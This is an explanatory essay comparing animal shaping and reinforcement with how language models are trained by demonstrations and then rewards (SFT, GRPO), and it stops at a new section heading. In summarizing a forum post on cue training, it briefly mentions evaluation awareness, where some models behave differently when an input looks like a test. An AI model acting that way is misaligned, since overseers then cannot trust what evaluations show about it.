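# What behavior analysis teaches about training language models with demonstrations and then rewards

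## How behavior is shaped, how models are trained, and what counts as a counterpart

Behavior analysis is the scientific study of how the behavior of animals and people changes in response to events around them, "especially the results of behavior" (Association for Behavior Analysis International, *Letter to Editors*, 2026). The American psychologist B. F. Skinner laid its experimental foundations from the 1930s on, mostly with rats and pigeons. Trainers, teachers and therapists have since applied its methods to dogs, zoo animals, schoolchildren and patients. One of its central techniques is shaping, in which a trainer teaches an animal an act it has never performed by giving it food for rough approximations and then for closer and closer ones.

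Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, in an order that an animal trainer would find familiar. After the model has learned to predict enormous amounts of text, developers give it examples of good responses and adjust it to make those responses more probable. Then the model produces its own responses, a program or a person scores them, and further adjustments favor whatever scored well. Behavior analysts know a good deal about how such a sequence can go wrong. Their learners wait for help instead of acting, keep up habits that were reinforced by coincidence, and sometimes respond in a burst when the food stops. Whether models go wrong in the same ways and for the same reasons is an open question, but people tend to assume too early that they do because both fields use the terms "reinforcement" and "reward".

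### Reinforcement, extinction, shaping and prompts

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, give the example of a child who gets to watch a favorite television show after finishing homework and then finishes homework more often. The show is a reinforcer because of this effect alone. Skinner held that the only way to find out whether an event reinforces a response is to make it follow the response and watch the frequency. If praise does not make the child finish homework more often, it is not a reinforcer for that child, even if the parent meant it to be.

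Extinction means no longer reinforcing a behavior that used to be reinforced, and also the decline in the behavior that usually follows. Leaf and colleagues describe a teacher who stops giving attention to tantrums that used to earn it. Extinction differs from forgetting because the animal has to make the response and get nothing for it, rather than just let time pass. Pigeons have kept responding at length in extinction sessions held six years after their last reinforced response, so disuse alone seems to weaken a response very little. The history of reinforcement matters far more. A pigeon that has received food only for an occasional peck may peck as many as 10,000 times without food before extinction is nearly complete.

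Punishment is a different process, in which an event follows a response and makes it less frequent. For example, a teacher says "No" when a pupil answers "four" to one plus one, and the pupil gives that answer less often afterwards.

Shaping combines reinforcement and extinction. Skinner wanted a hungry pigeon to peck a small spot on the wall of its box. Waiting for the first peck could have taken hours, days or weeks, so he gave the bird food when it turned slightly toward the spot from anywhere in the box. Turning became more frequent. He then withheld food until the bird took a small step toward the spot, then until it stood nearer, then until its head moved forward, and finally until its beak touched the wall. With a bird already used to the box and the food tray, this usually took two or three minutes. The standard a movement must meet to earn food at each stage is called the criterion.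 A movement that met the previous criterion but fails the new one undergoes extinction.

Shaping works because behavior varies. If the trainer feeds a pigeon for holding its head a little higher than usual, the whole range of heights shifts upward, and the top of the new range includes heights that the bird almost never reached before. Those heights become the next criterion. Each step therefore needs some variation to choose from and a criterion that a fair number of responses already meet. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* gives the textbook definition of shaping as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. It also traces the word "shaping" to Skinner's "How to Teach Animals" and lists zoo staff's later uses of the method, including getting grizzly bears to cooperate in giving blood samples.

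The pecking pigeon shows the steps of shaping very well, but it is weaker evidence that the steps were needed. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit up a key just before grain arrived in the feeder, whether or not the bird did anything. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, with no shaping. The light predicted food, which was enough to make them peck. Skinner had noticed something similar, remarking that the peck itself usually appears ready-made once the head is close. Head height is better evidence that shaping is needed, since pigeons have no ready-made habit of holding their heads at a level an experimenter chose.

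A prompt is extra help that makes the right response occur so that the trainer can reinforce it. If a trainer says "sit", presses a puppy's hindquarters to the floor and then gives it a treat, the press is the prompt. The trainer must eventually withdraw this help, or the puppy may sit only when pressed. AI developers also use "prompt" for the text a user types to a model. To keep the two apart, that text is an "input" here, and extra help placed in it during training is a "hint".

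Applied behavior analysis, or ABA, applies these principles to behavior that matters in people's lives. In one of its first published cases, retold by Leaf and colleagues, Wolf and coworkers treated a young autistic boy who risked losing his sight. They used shaping, extinction and other procedures to reduce his tantrums and get him to wear his glasses, and six months later his mother reported that he still wore them. Autism is still the profession's main focus. According to *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, more than 81% of board-certified behavior analysts serve autistic clients.

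Autistic advocates and others contest parts of this practice. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) objects that ABA teaches autistic children to hide their traits and that autism therapies often override consent. Its Easy Read edition counts attention among a person's basic needs, which is hard to reconcile with withholding attention to extinguish a behavior. Other critics, summarized in *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children*, say that reinforcement and physical prompting themselves put too much weight on compliance. Leaf and colleagues reply that the evidence for ABA's effectiveness is extensive and that the electric shocks of the 1960s are now rare exceptions. *In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice* calls much of the online criticism fallacious.

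### Demonstration training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a response, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. The model with weights $\theta$ gives token $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the input and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response already written. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

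Demonstration training, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, starts from an input and an example response $y^*$ that a person or another model wrote. The developer changes the weights to make this quantity smaller:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the example's tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program computes which way to move each weight to lower the total, moves all the weights a small step, and goes on to the next example. Tokens that the model gave a low probability produce the largest corrections.

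The sum should run over the response only. *Sam Marks's Shortform* describes training on the whole chat transcript, including the user's questions, as by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research. This also trains the model to write the user's questions, which researchers rarely want.

The example response need not resemble anything the model would have written itself, and the formula has no term for quality. The update raises the probability of every token in the demonstration, including those in clever steps and those in verbal tics. Because nothing the model did has had a consequence, demonstration training is not reinforcement in the behavior analyst's sense. It is closer to imitation, or to physical guidance like the hand on the puppy's back.

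### Reward training

In reward training the model writes the response and something else scores it: a checking program, a person, or a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. The score is the reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the general aim of such methods as choosing a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and here the policy is the language model itself. When there is one response and one score per input, the sum has a single term:

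$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible response $y$, with $r(x,y)$ as its reward. Nobody can compute it, because there are far too many responses, and nobody can trace how the weights affect the checker's verdict, because the checker is a separate program. A short piece of calculus gets around both problems. The weights influence $J$ only through the probabilities, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

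$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is an average over responses drawn from the model. This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, the program lets the model write some responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward.

The policy gradient closely resembles the SFT formula because both raise the log-probability of a response, token by token. In reward training, the model produces the response, and the reward multiplies the update. With rewards of 1 and 0 and nothing else added, reward training would amount to demonstration training on the model's own correct answers.

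In practice, developers subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and multiply by the difference, $A = r - b$, which is called the advantage. The baseline is an estimate of how well the model typically does on this input. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities always sum to 1 and a uniform push on all of them cancels out. But it makes the gradient estimate from a few samples much less noisy. A response becomes more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, whatever its raw reward.

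Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from repetition. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt competes with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Most comparisons with behavior analysis will use the same example, in which a small model must learn to solve hard mathematics problems unaided. The model makes $G = 16$ attempts at each problem, and a checker gives each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The advantages then depend only on how many of the 16 attempts succeed.

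| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

When only one of the 16 attempts succeeds, training strongly reinforces it, and when only one fails, training discourages it equally strongly. When all 16 fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives problems with mostly successes or mostly failures more weight than they would have under the plain policy gradient.

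The update itself has two safety catches. Training programs often take several steps on the same batch of attempts, so by the second step the weights no longer match the ones that produced the batch. GRPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between its probability now and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

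Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$. With clipping, once the probability of a token in a successful attempt has risen by the fraction $\epsilon$, raising it further gains nothing on that batch. In a failed attempt, lowering a token's probability by more than that fraction likewise gains nothing. The last term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model that reward training started from. Some training runs leave this term out. The advantage $A_i$ has no token index, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it was part of the decisive step or an unhelpful one.

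The formulas show that a positive advantage, rather than a reward, corresponds to a reinforcer as defined by its effect. If all 16 attempts in a group earn a reward of 1, none of them is reinforced. If an attempt earns 0 while another in its group succeeds, the update lowers the probability of the failed attempt. By the functional definition, this is closer to punishment than to extinction. When a pigeon pecks without getting food, the apparatus only withholds the food, and the pecking declines because of processes in the bird.

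Skinner argued that reinforcing one response also strengthens every other response that shares elements with it. Something similar happens in language models. All of a model's responses depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one correct solution more probable usually does the same for similar solutions. This lets the model improve on problems it has never attempted, but it also spreads any accidental features that the successful attempts had in common.

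### Three questions and three verdicts

Behavior analysis and language model training use such similar vocabularies that we can easily find a model behavior that resembles a pigeon's. Three questions help to decide how significant the resemblance is.

1. Does the arrangement that produces the phenomenon in animals or people exist in the model's training?
2. Does the update rule produce the phenomenon?
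3. Does the remedy that works on animals or people also work on models?

If every answer is yes, the model behavior is a real counterpart. If the arrangement matches and the remedy works but the mechanism is different, it is a partial counterpart. If the two only resemble each other, it is a surface likeness. For some phenomena, nobody has tried the remedy on a model, so the verdict is provisional.

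What a developer can borrow from behavior analysis depends on whether the counterpart is real, partial or only a surface likeness. With a real counterpart, a developer can reasonably bet that behavior analysts' other findings about the phenomenon also apply to the model, including when it appears, how long it lasts and what makes it worse. With a partial counterpart, the remedy transfers, but there is no reason to expect the finer details to apply, because they came from a mechanism that the model lacks. A surface likeness provides only an idea for an experiment.

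Satiation fails the test because its likeness to anything in model training is superficial. A pigeon that has eaten its fill stops working for grain, and a model that has received a great deal of reward on a set of problems stops changing. But the arrangement is missing, since no quantity in the model fills up as rewards come in. The model stops changing because the advantages are zero once all 16 attempts succeed. The remedies also differ. A day without food makes the pigeon work for grain again, while a model is exactly the same after a day's pause and needs harder problems to resume learning.

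Hunger is the first of several differences that bear on these questions. An experimenter keeps a pigeon hungry because a well-fed one will not perform even a well-trained response, so its rate of pecking at any moment reflects both what it has learned and how long ago it ate. A model has no counterpart to hunger. Eating also takes time, and the bird cannot peck while it is at the food tray. When the food stops, its rate of pecking can rise simply because it has more time to peck. In a training program, reward is a number that the program reads in an instant, and the model does not pause to consume it.

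Skinner also described emotional responses in pigeons when the food failed to come. They turned away from the key, cooing and flapping their wings, then went back to pecking, then broke off again. He compared them to a child whose tricycle has jammed. The formulas above contain no term for such responses, and researchers know of no frustration response built into the update. A model may still write exasperated sentences because it learned from text in which frustrated people do so.

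A model can also answer the same input many times from the same state. The 16 attempts in the running example all come from identical weights, and none affects the others. A pigeon can't do this because each peck changes the bird. Researchers can also save a copy of the weights, train two copies with only one setting different, and compute the probability of a response directly instead of counting how often it occurs. This makes models much better experimental subjects than pigeons. Because a claim about a training effect is easy to check, at least on a small model, there is less excuse for basing it on analogy.

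The difference that causes the most confusion is when learning happens. A pigeon learns whenever it acts, but a model's weights normally change only during training. The model's behavior can still shift a good deal within one conversation, because each new token depends on all the text so far. If a user tells a chatbot three times that its answer is wrong, the fourth answer may be wilder than the first. This can look like an animal in extinction, but the weights have not changed, and a fresh conversation starts from the old probabilities. Chatbots that save notes about a user carry something over, but this doesn't change the weights either. Researchers can learn little about one kind of change from evidence about the other. They can show an effect of training by comparing the model's responses to the same inputs before and after weight updates, and an effect within a conversation by holding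 the weights fixed and comparing early turns with late ones. The policy gradient and GRPO describe only changes across updates, so the second of the three questions applies directly only to those changes.

### A neuroscientist's six proposals

On 17 December 2025, a biologist who writes as foodforthought posted *Alignment Fine-Tuning* on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. The post draws lessons from operant conditioning, which is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. The author has trained rats and mice this way for 20 years and acknowledges not being an AI researcher. The alignment researcher Alex Turner suggested writing the list, which has six proposals in descending order of the author's enthusiasm.

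The first is to train early. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations faster and more reliably than adult rats. Foodforthought therefore suspects that developers should begin reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, as soon as a model can do anything identifiably good or bad, and repeat it throughout training. The author's favored explanation for the rat result is that mammals are programmed to be highly plastic while they depend on their parents. That explanation is speculative, and models have no period of parental dependence. The author also argues that the weights hold less information early in training, so there may be less to work against. This second argument doesn't depend on the biology and could well be right, and the author puts it first among the things to test.

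The second proposal is based on clicker training. A dog that gets a biscuit several seconds after doing the right thing may not connect the two, so trainers sound a click at the exact moment of the right movement and give the biscuit later. The equivalent for models would be feedback on particular tokens or segments, marking where the reasoning went wrong. The analogy fits rather well here, because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a single score at the end doesn't identify which step was responsible for it. Developers already had this idea. Murphy's overview has a section on process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, unlike outcome reward models, which score the result.

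Third, the author describes what he or she calls escape behaviors. An animal that has just chosen wrongly may not know what would have been right, so the trainer shows it the right response (the author's example is pushing a puppy into a sit) and immediately repeats the same trial. A developer could likewise let the model redo an input straight after a bad response, or return to the point where its reasoning began to fail. Human raters could also pick a better answer from the model's ten most probable alternatives, because the model is already close to producing those. The group of 16 attempts achieves part of this by using right and wrong responses to the same input in a single update, though without a correction in between.

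The fourth and fifth proposals concern cues. A dog that sits on command in a training class may not sit at home, because it has learned the word together with the place and the biscuit in the trainer's hand. The remedy is to vary everything that should not affect the response. Foodforthought links this problem to evaluation awareness, the tendency of some models to behave differently when the input looks like a test. The opposite fault is responding to too many cues, as when a bird gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly and then avoids all insects. Trainers correct this by presenting the right cue and the one most similar to it in the same session and reinforcing a different response to each. Foodforthought does not explain how to apply this to models, remarking only that it seems self-evident.

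The last proposal, on extinction, best shows the purpose of the three questions. A puppy that has learned not to jump up at people starts jumping again if nobody enforces the rule at home. Foodforthought at first assumed that chatbots keep updating their weights from each user's feedback, which might wear away a developer's training in the same way. After readers pointed out that weights are generally fixed once a model is in use, Foodforthought corrected the post, moved the ideas that depend on such updating to the end, and kept a design for when it becomes common. In that design, each adjustable weight would be the sum of three parts: its value at release, a modifier that learns fast from the user and soon decays, and a modifier that learns and decays slowly. While the weights stay fixed, though, the conditions that produce extinction in the puppy do not exist for the model, however much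 its manner may drift during a long chat.

The post's companion from the day before, *A Primer on Operant Conditioning*, uses "negative reinforcement" for outcomes that make a behavior rarer. Behavior analysts call that punishment. They use "negative reinforcement" for making a behavior more frequent by taking something unpleasant away, as when a driver fastens the seat belt and the alarm stops.

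Shaping is not among the six. In the closing remarks, the author lists it with other methods left out, including chaining (teaching a long sequence one link at a time) and "jackpots" for breakthroughs. The author omitted each one because it is already very widely used or because it seems less promising, but doesn't say which reason applies to which method. The running example does not use shaping, because the checker gives a nearly correct solution the same 0 as nonsense, and this criterion stays the same from the first attempt to the last.

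## Demonstrating first: giving reward something to work on

A small model may never solve a hard problem unaided, so a checker that gives no reward for near misses may leave it with nothing to learn from at the start of training. Animal trainers face the same difficulty, because they can't reinforce an act that the animal never performs.

A trainer can wait for the learner to perform the act on its own, which works for something a dog does every day, such as lying down. With Skinner's pigeon, the wait could have lasted days. Shaping shortens the wait but doesn't remove it, since the bird still has to make the first slight turn by itself. A trainer can also model the act, if the learner already imitates, or physically guide the learner through it, as with the hand on the puppy's hindquarters.

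Demonstration training looks most like modeling, because the example is someone else's performance. But a child who watches a teacher tie a shoelace must still tie one, and the teacher then praises the child's own attempt. In demonstration training, the model makes no attempt. In that respect it is a little like guiding the puppy, except that the press only makes the puppy sit once, and the treat makes it sit more often later. The weight update makes the example more probable without any reward, so it acts as both the prompt and the reinforcer.

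### When all sixteen attempts fail

When all 16 attempts in a GRPO group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, call this advantage collapse. They point out that it often happens on the problems that matter most for extending what the model can do. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the penalty still applies, but it only pulls the weights back toward their starting values.

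When a pigeon gets no food, its unreinforced movements become rarer and it does other things instead, some of which the trainer may be able to use. But a model that has failed 16 times is exactly as likely to fail the next 16 attempts as it was before.

How often this happens depends on $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempts are independent, so all $G$ of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Any other result is a mixed group, which has at least one success and one failure and so gives the model something to learn from. The chance of a mixed group is

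$$s(p;G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For very small $p$ this is close to $Gp$. With the 16 attempts of the running example, it works out as follows.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a mixed group | Groups needed, on average, to get one mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 625 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 1.0 |

Demonstrations can help even if the model still fails most of the time. If they raise its success rate on a problem from 0.001 to 0.1, groups of attempts that include both successes and failures become about 50 times as common. A developer can also get more of these mixed groups by drawing many more attempts, or by putting a hint or the opening of a correct solution in the input.

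### DeepSeek-R1 with and without starting examples

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model, R1-Zero, without demonstrations. They applied GRPO directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. The model made 16 attempts at each question and earned reward for a correct final answer in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

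R1-Zero's base model could already produce plausible solutions, though. When a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. Guo and colleagues attribute the base model's ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in its training text. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore been trained on a great many demonstrations, but not in a separate stage.

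R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the public model, R1, the team went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples. They made these by sampling R1-Zero's solutions, keeping the correct and readable ones, and having people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style. They did this mainly to make the model pleasant to use. The table gives scores at several stages.

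| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the starting examples | R1 after its first reward training | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

A few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before it had any reward training of its own. Part of that gain came from R1-Zero's reward training, because the examples were R1-Zero's successes. The model trained on them did worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. But R1-Zero had already completed its reward training, so the base model is the fairer comparison.

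The later columns also don't show whether the examples helped or hindered the reward training that followed. The team also began rewarding R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its accuracy, and trained it on about 800,000 more examples before the final stage. The experiment does show that a developer can skip demonstrations when the model already succeeds occasionally.

### Habits matter more than right answers

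Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked what a model must already do for reward training to help it. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started out about equally bad at the game, but after 250 steps of identical reward training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

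Before the reward training began, Qwen checked its results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set itself subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did. The researchers then gave Llama a small amount of demonstration training on Countdown solutions that showed these habits, written by another model, and repeated the reward training. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when every demonstrated solution ended in a wrong answer. When meaningless filler of the same length replaced the reasoning in the demonstrations, Llama scored only roughly 30 to 35%, so longer responses alone did not explain the improvement.

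The wrong-answer result is the most useful one for a trainer. It shows that demonstrations can fail the criterion for reward and still work, but they must contain behavior that will sometimes lead the model to meet it. A model that backtracks from a dead end gets several tries within one response, which raises its chance of solving puzzles it has never seen. Reward training then makes backtracking more frequent because it occurs in successful attempts. Reward training also weakens habits that don't lead to reward. When the demonstrations contained all four habits, it strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

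To test whether the examples had to come from Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on mathematical web documents rewritten to keep these habits. This also raised Llama's performance to Qwen's, while similar documents without the habits helped little. These results come from one game and two small models, and they expect the useful habits to vary by task.

### Too much demonstration

The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position in a response sum to 1, so when training raises the probability of the demonstration's token, it lowers the total probability of the others. After enough of this training, the model writes nearly the same solution every time. Its average accuracy can keep rising as its solutions become less varied, so accuracy is a poor measure of how much variety remains.

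A model that solves every problem half the time has the same accuracy as one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. But nearly all of the first model's groups of attempts at a problem include both successes and failures, while none of the second model's do, so the second model can't learn anything from reward on these problems.

Real models show milder versions of this. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that high accuracy after demonstration training does not lead to high accuracy after reward training. *PriFT* (2026) reports that a variant of demonstration training called DFT produced a better model than the ordinary kind, but that model gained less from the reward training that followed. The shortfall was largest in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025),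 a gentler variant kept the model's entropy higher, meaning the model spread its probability over more tokens. That model improved slowly at first under reward training but ended above the model given standard demonstration training.

Two models can perform alike until reward training begins. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that take actions in a software environment and read what comes back. Developers normally train an agent to reproduce only the actions in a demonstration. An agent also trained to predict the environment's replies scored about the same after demonstrations but did better after GRPO. It also kept more of its entropy. *SED-SFT* (2026) addresses the narrowing directly by adding a loss term that encourages variety where several tokens would be reasonable.

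A model that starts higher has less to gain from reward training, so a smaller gain is not always a sign of damage. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) varied the number of passes through the starting examples. More passes led to smaller gains from reward training, but the models that started stronger still finished stronger. The paper also found that imitation can do harm if it still dominates training after reward begins. The model then stays stuck in the experts' patterns, and training may collapse.

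Too much demonstration training does the clearest damage when the rules of the task change. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained models on a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. Llama-3.2-11B's score on this changed version rose to 17.52% early in demonstration training and then fell to 8.97%, while its score on the original game kept improving. Reward training raised its score on the changed version to 15.38%. Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell from 19.67% to 17.09%, then returned to 19.66%. When demonstration training had gone on too long, reward training could not reverse all of the loss.

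Like demonstrations, reward training can narrow the range of a model's answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that this happens even on questions the model has never solved, and that the trained model ends up solving fewer of its training questions than the base model does with repeated sampling.

### Does reward training create abilities?

If reward training can only make existing solutions more frequent, demonstrations must supply everything new. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reward training has this limit, mostly using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

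*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with reward-trained versions of them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version at 128 attempts. As one training run progressed, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

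Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems those models had solved, to check whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. Most of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The team also tested a model trained on demonstrations from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. On this evidence, demonstrations, unlike reward training, extend the range of problems a model can solve.

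Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, disagree. They reason that if a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.0024. If reward training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 0.17. To test this, they invented four algebraic systems, gave models reward training on single operations only, and then set them problems that required two to five operations. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. Afterwards, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had already mastered.

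A model that fails 128 times may still have a small chance of success. With a success rate of 0.0024, it has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and about a 91% chance in 1,000. Some of Wang and colleagues' "new" abilities might therefore have appeared in the untrained model if it had been given more attempts. They accept that reward training may add no new knowledge, and define an ability as something a model can do within a realistic number of attempts. Much of the dispute is about that definition. For someone using the model, going from one success in 400 attempts to one in six is practically a new ability.

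*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a response the improvement comes from. A small base model solved 120 AIME problems in 10.0% of attempts, and its reward-trained version did so in 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, nine tenths of the gain from reward training. Just forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced about a third of the gain.

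The 4% figure understates the change, because each substituted token influences everything after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. Still, the base model generated almost all of the text. Where the two models disagreed, using the base model's first choice instead of the trained model's recovered much less of the gain. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reward training reduces variety.

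If Yue and colleagues are right, reward training resembles feeding a pigeon for a peck it already makes now and then. Wang and colleagues' result is closer to chaining, although their training strengthened the links separately and never rewarded the whole sequence. Neither experiment tests shaping, because neither moved the criterion closer to the target in stages. Both leave a place for demonstrations, because reward gives a model nothing to learn from directly on a problem it practically never solves. Any improvement on such a problem has to come from demonstrations or from practice on easier problems that share its steps.

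### When to stop demonstrating

The formula for mixed groups suggests a way to decide when to switch from demonstrations to rewards, though the experiments above did not test it. A developer saves the model at intervals during demonstration training and has each saved version make 16 attempts at a sample of the problems planned for reward training. More demonstrations are worthwhile while the share of problems with all 16 attempts wrong keeps falling. Once that share levels off, further gains in accuracy come mainly from problems the model could already solve sometimes, and the developer can switch to reward training. The share of mixed groups alone is not a reliable guide, because it also falls when the model starts getting every attempt right.

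A second check is to test the model on a version of the task with changed rules, like the card game with kings worth 13, because its score there can fall while its score on the ordinary task is still rising. The most direct test is a short run of reward training from several of the saved versions, since models that score alike before reward training can differ after it. If the developer can do only a little reward training, it makes sense to demonstrate for longer, because the model will have less chance to improve later.

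Like other learners, a language model needs a starting repertoire before reward can work. Reward training, like reinforcement, acts only on responses the learner has produced. If no response in a group succeeds, every advantage is exactly zero, and reward gives the model no update. After training on demonstrations of useful habits, Llama went from gaining little from reward to gaining as much as Qwen. Too many demonstrations can do harm, because demonstration training changes the model's response probabilities directly. Modeling a behavior or guiding a puppy by hand doesn't do this, so developers have to learn the limits of demonstration training from experiments on models.

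## Raising the standard for reward in steps

Once a learner does something worth reinforcing, the trainer has to decide how much more to ask for, and when. Trainers hear two standard warnings. If the new criterion is too far ahead of the animal's current behavior, almost nothing earns food, and the behavior trained so far undergoes extinction. If the trainer stays at one stage too long, the animal may settle into that approximation and stop producing the variations that the next stage needs.

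The right size for a step depends on how much the learner's behavior varies. Suppose the heights at which a pigeon holds its head follow a bell curve. With a criterion one standard deviation above the average, about 16 movements in 100 earn food. At two standard deviations about 2 in 100 do, and at three about 1 in 740. A bird that has only just learned to raise its head will probably stop raising it long before it meets the highest criterion.

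In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980) varied the size and speed of the steps. They gave pigeons grain for pecking at a particular place in an area ten inches wide, and moved that place back and forth across the area. Steps of every size from 0.5 to 3 inches shifted where the birds pecked, and larger steps shifted it farther. Some birds earned 25 reinforcers at each step and others as many as 400, but moving quickly through the steps worked about as well as moving slowly. The team concluded that rapid and fairly large steps are the most efficient.

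Neither warning seems very serious, at least for pecking, since even 400 reinforcers in one place did not fix the birds' pecking there. But pigeons scatter their pecks widely even when pecks at every location are reinforced equally, so a stray peck could probably have landed three inches away. A step requiring a movement the bird never made would be a harder test.

Many laboratories use a fixed rule for when to make a task harder. In *Perirhinal and Postrhinal Damage Have Different Consequences on Attention*, rats had to respond to a light that was shortened in stages from 64 seconds to one second. A rat advanced to the next stage after scoring above 75% on two consecutive days. From the 32-second stage on, it also advanced if it had not met this standard after ten sessions. Control rats took about 36 sessions to finish all the stages, and rats with damage to the perirhinal cortex took about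 55. Seven of the eight damaged rats advanced at least once without meeting the standard, and their later scores tended to stay below 75%, though the damage itself may explain that.

### The percentile schedule

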